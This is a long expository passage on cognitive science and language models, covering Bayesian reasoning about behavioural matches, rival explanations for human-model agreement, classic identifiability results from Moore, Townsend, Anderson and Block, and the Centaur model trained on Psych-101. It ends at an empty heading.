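The odds of a shared process after a match equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the process is shared divided by its probability if it isn't. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4, or 0.25, which is a 20% probability. The table shows the resulting odds for two tests.

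| Test | Chance of a match if the process is shared | Chance of a match if it differs | Odds after a match | Odds after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to match | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.125 |
| Hard to match | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.25 | 0.03 |

A match on the easy test raises the probability of a shared process from 20% to 22%, while a match on the hard test raises it from 20% to 69%. The difference comes entirely from P(M | D), the probability that a system with a different process would also match.

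On the easy test, a match raises the odds of a shared process by an eighth, but a mismatch cuts them in half. Researchers who celebrate the matches on such a test and explain away the mismatches, the habit Guest and Martin describe, are therefore giving more weight to the less informative result.

Collecting more easy matches helps less than it seems to. Even if the matches were independent, it would take 19 of them to move the odds as far as one match on the hard test, and they rarely are. If a model matches people on one bias because it learned from human text, it will probably match them on the next for the same reason, so the second match adds almost no evidence.

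The formula may also explain why behaviour is so convincing from another person. We already have good reasons to think other people's minds work roughly like ours, since they have similar brains and similar childhoods. If the odds of a shared process start at 20 to 1, even a weak match leaves them above 20 to 1. We don't have those reasons for a language model, so the odds start lower and the same answer should persuade us less.

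Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the numbers in the table are only illustrations. P(M | D) is especially hard to estimate because "a different process" covers many possibilities. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the rival explanations, then

P(M | D) = Σⱼ P(Rⱼ | D) × P(M | Rⱼ).

This sum stays high if even one plausible rival would almost always produce a match. Some rivals make exactly the same predictions as the process they mimic, so no amount of matching data of that kind can distinguish the two.

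### When a good fit is uninformative

Psychologists made a version of this argument long before language models. Roberts and Pashler (2000), in *How persuasive is a good fit?*, criticised the practice of adjusting a theory's free parameters to fit the data closely and then citing the fit as support for the theory. They argued that a reader also needs to know how flexible the theory is, how firmly the data rule out results the theory cannot fit, and how likely other outcomes were.

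Suppose a theory of memory predicts that people will recall between 60% and 70% of a list, and they recall 65%. If every result from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand, the theory had a 10% chance of fitting by luck. A rival theory that permits any result was certain to fit, so its fit is no evidence that it is right. Noisy data would also weaken the evidence for the first theory. With a margin of error of 30 points either way, any result from 30% to 100% would have counted as a fit, raising the chance of fitting by luck to 70%. And if earlier studies had always found about 65%, any theory built to match them would have fitted this result too.

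In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler argue that a good fit supports a theory only if the theory could plausibly have failed to fit. Critics had cited Kepler's work as an example of good fits supporting a theory that lasted. Roberts and Pashler replied that Kepler's work was good practice because anyone could see which observations would have contradicted his theory.

Language models are very flexible in this sense. Training adjusts billions of parameters, and the same architecture that learned to favour 7 could have learned to favour 3 from different text. Researchers add more flexibility when they choose among prompts, linking hypotheses and dozens of models, then report the best result.

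But this criticism applies only partly to language models. Researchers who test a finished model on a new experiment do not adjust its parameters to fit that experiment, so the model can fail to match people, and often does. The important question is then whether training had already prepared the model to match people in some other way.

### Rival causes of agreement

There are at least five such routes. The arrows in the table mean "causes".

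| Rival cause | Path to the participants' answers | Path to the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | Human habits → answers | Human habits → text → pre-training → answers |
| Training on responses | Human habits and norms → answers | People's recorded choices or ratings → further training → answers |
| Published experiments | Human habits → answers | Participants' answers → published paper → pre-training → answers |
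| Cues in the items | Wording → meaning → answers | Wording → learned association → answers |
| Structure of the task | Rules and payoffs → answers | Rules and payoffs → answers |

When an experiment's results are in the training data, the model can reproduce the participants' answers. In most of the other cases, a common cause produces both sets of answers, just as hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and sunburn. Several of these explanations can apply at once. They show that a match could have occurred without a shared process, but they don't rule one out.

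### Human text

Models learn from human writing, so a bias that affects that writing may reappear in a model's answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested where models' biases come from. They measured 32 biases by comparing models' answers to pairs of prompts. In the anchoring test, for example, one prompt asked what share of a budget to allocate, and the other first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. A score of 1 means the strongest possible shift in the expected direction, 0 means no shift, and −1 means the strongest possible shift in the opposite direction.

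Itzhak and colleagues then studied two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had fine-tuned them (trained them further) on different sets of instructions. The researchers fine-tuned both pretrained models on both sets, three times each with different random seeds. They checked whether patterns of bias were more similar among models that shared instructions, which would suggest that the instructions created the biases, or among models that shared a pretrained base, which would suggest that pretraining did.

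The pretrained base mattered more than the instructions. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits the data, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by instructions 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern. But 0.104 is still a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal.

The experiment is only indirect evidence that human text causes the biases. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in the text they learned from, and either could explain the difference in their biases. The biases also did not show clearly before fine-tuning. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, both base models scored close to 0. After each was fine-tuned on its original instructions, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, which is the reverse of the human pattern. Pretraining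 seems to have set the direction in which fine-tuning pushed each model. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to pretrain the same architecture on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

### Training on people's choices and ratings

Some developers train models on the same kind of human behaviour that they later use to test them. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that researchers fine-tuned on more than ten million human decisions from psychological experiments. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that its close fit to human choices is unsurprising because it was trained to match them. Developers who train a model this way deliberately raise P(M | D) in the likelihood ratio.

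Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like computation, then explaining the model's outputs with the theories that explain people's. Suppose a psychologist thinks that people give high estimates after hearing a high number because they start from that number and adjust too little. If a model also gives high estimates after a high number, it would be a fallacy to conclude that it adjusts too little, since nobody has shown that it starts from any number or adjusts anything. Da Pelo and colleagues blame a "functionalist" outlook for this mistake, although functionalism in the philosophical sense requires the right relations among inner states as well as the right outputs.

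Ordinary post-training uses a different kind of human response, the ratings that people give to a model's outputs. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) measured how this affects agreement with human choices. They compared 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. The games involved dividing a sum of money, haggling over a price, deciding whether to trust a seller's word, or deciding whether to cooperate with a partner. For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and history of the game and read off the probability of each option.

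Base models predicted people's behavior better than their post-trained counterparts in 213 of the 235 usable comparisons, and the advantage remained when both models in a pair received identical prompts. The result reversed for one-off decisions, with post-trained models predicting better in 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries. The same reversal happened within the longer games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 in the later rounds.

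Shapira and colleagues explain this by what raters like. Raters approve of fair and cooperative answers, but people in long games also bluff and retaliate. A common form of post-training has an ideal result that shows the effect:

π*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β).

In this formula, π₀(x) is the base model's probability for response x, r(x) is the reward for that response, and β controls how close the trained model must stay to the base model. Suppose the base model correctly predicts that 40% of people will cooperate at some point in a game. If cooperation earns a reward of 1, retaliation earns 0 and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4. The model's prediction rises to 83%, which is less accurate because training favored the response people approve of over the one they usually choose.

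This is an explanation after the fact, and Shapira and colleagues say they cannot rule out all others. They have a good argument that post-training does not merely damage models, because a damaged model should do worse everywhere. Their results are also consistent with those of Itzhak and colleagues, because pretraining can predict a model's biases better than post-training does, while post-training still changes how well the model predicts people.

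In one-off games, people behave roughly as game theory textbooks recommend, and post-trained models lean towards the textbook answer. A researcher who tested only these games would find good agreement and might conclude that the models make decisions the way people do. The same models would match people poorly in repeated games once people began to hold grudges over earlier moves.

### Published experiments

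A model's training data may also have included descriptions of the experiment. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers deliberately added test questions to pre-training text. The models memorised the questions and used them when tested. Larger models memorise more and forget less, although enough training on fresh text can weaken the effect.

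Contamination is hard to detect from outside. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for it in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, by searching the web for the questions, checking whether accuracy fell when the questions changed form, and probing the models for stored text. In science and engineering, web search missed about 38 percentage points of the memorisation evident in the models' behaviour. The paper concludes that a substantial part of the models' performance on MMLU comes from recognising the questions.

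The evidence on contamination is more reassuring for psychology experiments. Wu and colleagues gave models without internet access the materials of published experiments and asked for each paper's title. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of 175 experiments, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. None of these three models matched people significantly better on the experiments where its guess was closer to the right title. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was 0.108, which with so few experiments is compatible with anything from no relation to about 0.25. A model could also have learned a result without learning the paper's title, so this test cannot rule out contamination.

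A language model may reproduce a human result just by recognising the type of experiment. A person who realises that a study is about conformity may start to behave as the researcher expects, which psychologists take care to prevent. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) treats a model's unawareness of the experiment as a condition for a valid simulation. It tests for this by giving the model the original instructions and asking it to identify the experiment and the expected result.

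A cleaner approach uses experiments the model cannot have read about. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses to 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. Accuracy remained high for studies that were unpublished when the model's training data ended.

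Memorised results therefore cannot explain most of this agreement, but it could still arise without a shared process. A human forecaster can predict that a leaflet will raise support for a policy by three points without being persuaded by it. GPT-4 may likewise have learned how people tend to respond without going through anything like the steps that produce their responses.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) sets a strict standard for ruling out leaked data. Researchers must train their own model, use one with open training data, or study only situations they can show arose after the model's training data ends. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, recommends using new test items and comparing base models with tuned ones. Together, these steps would help separate memorised results from the effects of post-training.

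### Cues in the test items

Even a new test item can contain words that point to the usual answer. A story in which someone steals from a widow will get a low moral rating from people who have thought about what happened, and also from a system that has only learned to associate "steals" and "widow" with disapproval. To tell the two apart, a researcher can change a few words so that the thief is recovering stolen property. People's ratings should then rise sharply, while the system's should barely change.

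Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Slight changes in wording significantly reduced the similarity between human and model ratings, though the size of the reduction varied between models. We would expect this result if the models relied partly on surface cues, a possibility that critics have also tested in Centaur, or if they had seen the original scenarios and their ratings during training. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but both count against inferring a shared process from the original match.

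Wu and colleagues also found that within a single topic, such as moral judgement, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people almost perfectly in some experiments and hardly at all in others. How closely it matched them varied widely even between experiments in the same paper. If a shared process of moral judgement produced the matches, they should be more consistent across experiments. The variation suggests that whether a model matches people depends a lot on the design of each experiment, though a shared process could also fail to produce matching outputs in some formats.

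### The structure of the task

When a task has only one right answer, competent systems give the same answer even if they reach it differently. Anyone who multiplies 7 by 8 correctly gets 56, whether from memory, by repeated addition or with a calculator. This cause of matching outputs is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't require any contact between the model and human data.

The one-off games in Shapira and colleagues' study allow a rough estimate of its size. Each game has two players with two options each. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Across 2,416 games and about 93,000 human decisions, people's choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62. The average correlation was 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for base models' predictions.

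If people and models shared only this tendency, the correlation between them would be roughly the product of the two figures, or about 0.25 for post-trained models and 0.17 for base models. A correlation of that size would be no evidence of a shared process beyond some sensitivity to the payoffs. Only agreement above this level, especially on the games where people depart from the equilibrium, would need another explanation.

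The estimate is crude because the competing explanations overlap. Shapira and colleagues point out that such games are standard textbook material, so models may have learned the usual answers from text instead of working them out from the payoffs.

### From the model to the mind

People also make the reverse inference, that if a language model talks like a person, perhaps a person thinks like a language model. Capraro (2026) uses the term *LLMorphism* for the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model. LLMorphism is a special case of mechanomorphism, a term from 1948 for interpreting human behaviour in terms of machines.

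Capraro suggests that the belief could spread in two ways. The first is by analogy, when people notice that human and model-generated language resemble each other and assume that the processes producing them do too. The second is through vocabulary. Earlier generations described the mind in terms of hydraulics, clockwork and computers, and people can now draw new metaphors from words such as "prompting", "training data" and "hallucination".

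A match that is weak evidence that models think like people is equally weak evidence that people think like models, because the likelihood ratio is the same in both directions. The popular claim that people are "just predicting the next word" also explains very little about how people think, even if it is true. Next-word prediction is the goal of pretraining, and it does not specify the steps a model uses to reach its predictions.

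Capraro accepts some comparisons. People also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, though theories that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input do not imply that it resembles a language model. The bias is to turn partial similarities into a general account of the mind that leaves out bodies, emotions, childhood and responsibility to others. This is a fair criticism of the general account, but it does not rule out narrower claims, such as that a reader, despite having a body and a childhood, processes a sentence in some of the same steps as a model.

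Capraro introduces LLMorphism as a new concept and reports no direct evidence of how common the belief is or what effects it has. Its possible consequences are hypotheses. For example, teachers might accept a fluent answer as proof of understanding, or doctors might give too much weight to what patients say and too little to how they look.

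## Mathematical results on what behaviour cannot reveal

Between 1956 and 1981, a mathematician, two psychologists and a philosopher showed how to construct rival processes that exactly mimic the behaviour of very broad classes of system. The constructions rely on the rival having as much time, memory or freedom as it needs, so critics have mostly asked whether real systems have that much.

### Moore's sealed machines

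The mathematician Edward Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, imagined an experimenter studying a machine in a sealed box. The machine has a finite number of states. At each step the experimenter enters a symbol, and the machine moves to a state that depends only on its current state and that symbol. The machine then shows an output that depends only on the new state. The experimenter may enter any symbols and record every output, but may not open the box.

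Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine of this kind, because other machines would always have given the same outputs so far but would give different ones later. For an experiment of 1,000 steps, one such machine is the original with an added counter that freezes the output from step 1,001 onwards. It needs about a thousand times as many states, but its outputs during the experiment would be identical to the original's.

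This is the ordinary problem of induction in an exact form, and a longer experiment would expose the altered machine. Machines that differ inside but never differ in their outputs are a harder problem for anyone who wants to infer a process from behaviour. Suppose the inputs are 0s and 1s, and the box reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At least two machines can do this:

| | Parity tracker | Four-state counter |
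|---|---|---|
| States | Even, Odd | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Effect of a 1 | Switch to the other state | Move up by one, or from 3 back to 0 |
| Effect of a 0 | None | None |
| Output | The name of the state | "Even" in 0 and 2, "odd" in 1 and 3 |

After two 1s, the tracker is back where it started, while the counter is in state 2. Both output "even", and their outputs will also match after any other sequence. The counter's state also encodes whether the number of 1s is a multiple of four, which the tracker's state does not. No experiment from outside can detect this difference, because it never affects an output.

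Complete input-output behaviour does determine the smallest machine that could produce it. Call two input histories equivalent if they lead to the same output now and after any further inputs. In the example, "1, 1" and "0" are equivalent, but "1" and "0" are not. Any machine with this behaviour must be in different states after histories that are not equivalent, because a machine in the same state responds to the same inputs with the same outputs. It therefore needs at least one state for each group of equivalent histories. A machine with exactly one state per group is the smallest possible, and all machines of that size are identical except for the names of their states. The example has two groups, so the smallest machine is the parity tracker. Merging the counter's states 0 and 2, and its states 1 and 3, turns it into the tracker.

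Behaviour sets a minimum on what a system must keep track of internally. If a reader's answers depend on who lied to whom three chapters ago, the reader must have stored something about the lie. But a system may store far more than the minimum, because neither evolution nor training has to produce the smallest system that would behave the same way.

An experimenter who knows a limit on the number of states can use a finite set of tests to check whether an unknown machine always behaves like a known one. If two machines with m and n states ever give different outputs, they do so on some sequence of at most m + n − 2 inputs. The experimenter can therefore check that a machine with no more than ten states always behaves like the two-state tracker by trying all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of ten symbols, restarting the machine before each one. With a limit of 50 states, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences,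 so the check is still possible in principle but very slow.

Researchers can restart a language model by opening a new conversation, but a person will remember the last question. Moore showed why this can matter, using a machine with four possible starting states. For any two of them, some experiment can tell them apart. Yet no single experiment is sure to identify the starting state, because either possible first input leads from two of them to the same state, after which they can't be distinguished. Psychologists have a similar difficulty when one question gives away the purpose of the next.

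### Serial and parallel processing

In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise a few digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Response times rose in a straight line, by about 38 milliseconds for each extra digit memorised. Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones serially (one after another) rather than in parallel (all at once). Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, credits this work with leading cognitive scientists to firmly associate straight-line increases in response time with serial processing.

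A system that compares items in parallel usually takes longer when there are more of them. If comparison times vary at random and the system has to finish every comparison, adding items lengthens the average wait for the slowest one. The table gives average times in milliseconds, assuming that a single comparison takes 40 on average and that its chance of finishing in the next instant never changes.

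| Items | Serial | Parallel, every item at full speed | Parallel, fixed capacity shared among unfinished items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 120 | 73 | 120 |
| 4 | 160 | 83 | 160 |

Sternberg's straight line ruled out parallel systems that run every comparison at full speed, since their times level off, but not those with limited capacity. In the last column, four comparisons each start at a quarter of full speed, and whenever one finishes, the others speed up. The next completion therefore always takes 40 milliseconds on average, exactly as in a serial search.

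The mimicry can extend beyond averages to the whole distribution of times. Suppose a system processes items A and B in parallel at rates of 2 and 1 per second, so that A takes half a second on average and B takes a second. Now take a serial system that starts with A with probability 2/3 and with B otherwise. It processes whichever item comes first at a rate of 3 per second, and then the other at that item's own rate. The probability density for A finishing at time s and B at a later time t is

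parallel: 2e^(−2s) × e^(−t)

serial: (2/3) × 3e^(−3s) × e^(−(t − s)) = 2e^(−2s) × e^(−t).

The two expressions are equal, and so are the ones for B finishing first:

parallel: e^(−s) × 2e^(−2t)

serial: (1/3) × 3e^(−3s) × 2e^(−2(t − s)) = e^(−s) × 2e^(−2t).

Both systems take 7/6 of a second on average to finish the pair. Even someone who recorded exactly when each item was finished, over millions of trials, could not tell which system had produced the times.

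Oddly, the serial system takes a third of a second on average to process B when B comes first, but a full second when B comes second. A psychologist could reasonably reject the system for this, but only on the basis of a belief about how serial systems behave, since the recorded times fit it perfectly. Townsend also warns that a serial model's equations can describe the behaviour of a parallel machine that does not work serially in any way.

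Researchers nevertheless kept treating straight lines as signs of serial search, often because they thought serial search was the simpler explanation. Townsend disagrees. With practice, people's response times often stop rising with the number of items, and it is arguably simpler to suppose that a parallel system gained capacity than that a serial system became parallel. Similarly, if a language model that writes out its reasoning used ten more tokens for every extra digit, its output length would rise in a straight line like people's response times, but this would not show that people search serially.

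### Designs that separate the two

Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart". One reason is that researchers have often confused the distinction with three others: how much capacity the system has, whether it stops as soon as it has enough information, and whether progress on one item affects progress on another. Better designs control or test these properties as well. Several of them look for conditions in which serial and parallel systems should respond differently:

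| Design | If processing is serial | If processing is parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Slow two processes, separately and together, when both must finish | The delays add up | The joint delay is less than the sum |
| Increase the number of targets when every item shown is a target and finding one is enough | Response time stays the same | Response time usually falls |
| Show five items together for 200 ms, or one at a time for 200 ms each | Accuracy is lower when they appear together | Accuracy is the same |
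| Show five items together for 200 ms, or one at a time for 40 ms each | Accuracy is the same | Accuracy is higher when they appear together |

To see how the design with two delays works, suppose two processes take exactly 300 milliseconds each, and an experimenter can slow either by 100. In a serial system, the total rises from 600 to 700 with one delay and to 800 with both. In a parallel system that waits for both processes, it rises from 300 to 400 with one delay and stays at 400 with both. In a parallel system that can respond as soon as either process finishes, it stays at 300 with one delay and rises to 400 with both. Real processing times vary, but Townsend reports proofs that the pattern holds for independent parallel processes in general: two delays together add less than the sum of their separate effects if the system waits for both processes, and more if it can respond after either.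 The design requires two manipulations that each affect only one process.

In the experiments that Townsend reviews, the results of adding targets mostly favoured parallel processing, and so did the results of designs with timed exposures. Another method, which compares response times across three versions of a matching task, suggested that people process simple patterns in parallel but have to process complex ones serially. Whether people work serially may therefore depend on the task.

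These designs do not rule out every conceivable mimic. A serial system that processes B faster when B comes first could also get faster as the number of targets grew. Results from adding targets are evidence against serial processing only if a serial system takes the same average time on its first item regardless of how many others remain. Researchers therefore rule out the mimic by combining new data with a restriction on what counts as a serial system.

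### Anderson: trading representation against process

During the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what people have in their heads when they picture something, such as their living room. Some thought the mental representation was like a picture, with information laid out in space. Others thought it was a set of propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, independent of any particular wording. Anderson (1978), who had earlier defended propositions, argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour could not settle the matter.

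The argument starts from the fact that a representation does nothing by itself. To predict behaviour, a theory also needs an encoding process E that turns a stimulus s into a representation, a process T that transforms the representation, and a decoding process D that turns the result into a response. The predicted response is D(T(E(s))). Now suppose that a function f converts every representation in this theory into one of a different kind, and that its inverse f⁻¹ converts it back. A rival theory can use the other kind of representation with these processes:

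E* = f E

T* = f T f⁻¹

D* = D f⁻¹

Here f E means "apply E, then f". Put together, the rival's processes give

D* T* E* = D f⁻¹ f T f⁻¹ f E = D T E,

because f⁻¹ undoes f each time. The rival gives the same response to every stimulus. It also goes through corresponding steps, so it can reproduce response times as well, provided that each step takes as long as its counterpart.

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Cooper and Shepard in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. People take longer the further the letter is from upright, which seems to suggest that they rotate a mental picture. A pictorial model would store the letter as a grid of 1s and 0s, turn the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compare it with a stored upright letter. With steps of 10 degrees, a letter tilted by 120 degrees needs 12 steps.

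The propositional rival stores a list of the letter's lines, with their lengths, the angles between them and the direction in which the letter points. It can change the recorded direction by 10 degrees at a time, which also takes 12 steps, without converting the list into a grid, rotating the grid and converting it back. Anderson considers slow changes to a number no more arbitrary than slow rotations of a picture. A computer could set the direction to upright in one step, but it could also rotate a grid in one step.

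### The critics and Anderson's answers

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, denied that the theorem supports Anderson's conclusions. One criticism concerns the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the two theories. This assumption restricts the theorem to propositional theories detailed enough to preserve every distinction that the pictures make. The description "a cat on a mat" fits many different pictures, so nobody could recover a particular picture from it. The theorem therefore does not cover theories in which mental descriptions are this sketchy.

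Hayes-Roth also argued that a difference in representation can change performance qualitatively. For example, a system that stores shapes as grids can check whether two shapes overlap by comparing them cell by cell, while a system that stores them as lists of lines has to calculate whether pairs of lines cross. More complicated outlines would slow down the second system but not the first. Anderson gets around such cases by assuming that the rival's operations are fast enough to keep pace with the original's. In 1978 nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out.

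Zenon Pylyshyn, who drew the distinction between weak and strong equivalence, objected in *Validating computational models* (1979) that psychologists want more from a theory than matching outputs. Response times can favour one of two theories that predict the same answers, if there is independent evidence about which basic operations the mind has and how long they take. Without such evidence, a theorist can choose whatever operation speeds fit the observed times. On this view, the remaining uncertainty is the kind every science faces, since some other theory always fits the data.

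Anderson replied to both critics in 1979 and maintained the main claim. The 1978 report already answers some of the objections. Anderson agreed that there would be a reason to reject a rival if even its simplest version had to convert its representations, run the original process and convert them back. In actual examples, though, a simpler version had always been found, as with the tilted letters.

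Another objection is that one theory predicted the result, while the other was only adjusted to fit it afterwards. Anderson replied that the prediction usually depends on assumptions about process as well as representation, so it supports the two together. The same representation would have predicted something else if combined with other processes.

Both sides are largely right because they defend different claims. Anderson showed that behaviour cannot support a claim about representation while the processes are left open. The critics showed that fewer representations remain possible once the processes are fixed independently. Fixing the processes has become easier for language models than it ever was for people, since researchers can count every operation a model performs and cannot assume that it runs faster than it does. They can also examine its internal activity, the kind of evidence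 Anderson thought might settle the matter for brains, although more than one explanation can sometimes fit a network's internals too.

Anderson's result still allows researchers to test models against behaviour. If a model makes a false prediction, the evidence against it also counts against every equivalent model. Anderson thought that finding any model that fitted all the known facts about imagery would be a greater achievement than deciding between pictorial and propositional accounts.

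### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that could pass a Turing test of fixed length without working anything out. Its programmers write down in advance every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour. Each time the judge types a message, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and sends the next reply from it.

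Block argued against the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever a judge types. The machine has this capacity, yet Block thought that it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking when they chose its replies. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The machine would be enormous. Suppose the judge's messages are 20 words long and, on average, ten different words would make sense at each point. There are then 10²⁰ possible messages. A sensible reply depends on what came before, so the table needs a separate entry for every sequence of the judge's messages. The machine's own replies do not add to the count, because the table fixes them.

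| Messages from the judge | Entries for the last reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 10⁴⁰ |
| 4 | 10⁸⁰ |
| 10 | 10²⁰⁰ |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even with one atom per entry, the table would run out of material at the fifth message.

One objection is that no physical system could hold such a table. Block accepted this but replied that his argument only needs the machine to be possible in principle. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly, anything with that capacity would be intelligent, including machines that nobody could build. This is a good reply to someone who is defining intelligence, but it does not help someone who wants to know how an actual system works, because an actual system that holds long, sensible conversations cannot be using Block's table.

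The size of a lookup table is a weaker reason to rule it out when a test is short and has fixed questions. MMLU, the multiple-choice exam on which models recognised many questions, has about 14,000 test questions with four options each. Each answer takes two bits, so the full answer key takes up about 3.5 kilobytes, plus whatever the system needs to recognise the questions. A model with eight billion parameters typically takes up about 16 gigabytes. That is enough room for the answers to every published psychology experiment, but not for every conversation people might have with the model.

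### Mimics with limited resources

Each of the four constructions allows the rival extra resources or freedom. Moore's altered machine has extra states, the serial mimic has processing speeds that vary with an item's position in the order, Anderson's rival has operations as fast as necessary, and Block's machine has unlimited storage. Fewer rivals can produce the same behaviour without these allowances.

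Time limits rule out many processes. Feldman and Ballard observed in 1982 that neurons need a few milliseconds for each step, so a person who answers within half a second can have taken only about a hundred successive steps. Any longer algorithm would have to do much of its work in parallel. A language model is also limited, because it computes each token by passing information through a fixed number of layers, such as 32 in the smallest Llama 3.1 model. A process that needs more successive stages than that has to spread over several tokens.

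A model pre-trained on 10¹³ tokens can have seen at most about one in ten million of the 10²⁰ sensible messages in the calculation above. So when it responds well to a new message, it is almost certainly not retrieving a stored reply to that exact message. It may still be adapting a reply to a similar message, or working out the meaning in a way that resembles what people do.

People and models also have different limits, which may leave different candidates for each. People can keep only a few unrelated items in mind at once, while a language model can refer back to thousands of earlier tokens. A model routinely goes over the whole text again for each new word, but someone listening to speech can't do this and has to rely on what they remember of the earlier words.

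## Centaur: a model trained to predict human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, July 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. It predicted those choices better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment the researchers compared. Other researchers soon began to test whether this success reveals anything about how people choose.

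### Training on ten million choices

Binz and colleagues rewrote 160 experiments as text by hand and called the collection Psych-101. It contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each document covers one participant's whole session. In a gambling task, for example, the document starts with the instruction to choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C. Each choice and its result follow in order, such as pressing C and losing 8 points, then pressing B and getting 0.

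The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and left those parameters unchanged. They added small trainable "adapters" to its layers. Where a layer multiplies its input X by a fixed matrix of weights W, the adapted layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are much smaller matrices and α sets how strongly they count. The adapters have 0.15% as many parameters as Llama, or about 105 million. Only errors in predicting human responses counted during training, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than the wording of the instructions.

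Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each prediction, Centaur received the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models. This means Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. In all but one experiment, Centaur did better than the specialised models, which included prospect theory for lotteries and several models of learning from reward.

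The comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit a specialised model to each participant separately, but in this comparison each model had one set of parameters for everyone. A model with a single learning rate cannot adjust to an unusually slow learner, while Centaur may detect the slow learning from the earlier part of the session.

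### The two-step task

One game, the two-step task, comes up repeatedly in the dispute. Players first choose one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On arrival, players choose one of two aliens, who may give them treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly, so players have to keep learning.

The game separates two ways of learning. Suppose ship A usually flies to the red planet and ship B to the blue one, and a player values both ships and both planets at 0.5. The player takes ship A, lands on the blue planet against the odds and gets treasure. If treasure is worth 1 and the player moves halfway towards each new result, something gains value and is now worth 0.75. A "model-free" learner credits ship A and takes it again. A "model-based" learner credits the blue planet, then works out which ship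 is more likely to go there:

A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675.

This player switches to ship B. People's choices usually suggest a mixture of the two.

Psych-101 includes the spaceship game but not the version with magic carpets, which Binz and colleagues also used to test Centaur. Two further tests changed more than the story. The figures are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

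| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with three options | The number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | The whole domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

Centaur's lead over Llama shows that training on human choices also helped with unfamiliar experiments. The other comparisons are less impressive. In the three-option game, the specialised model had to use parameters fitted to a two-option game, and it scored 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 from giving each option equal probability. The logic questions came from the Law School Admission Test, whose questions have five options. If all the responses were choices among five options, giving each equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

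### What the authors claim

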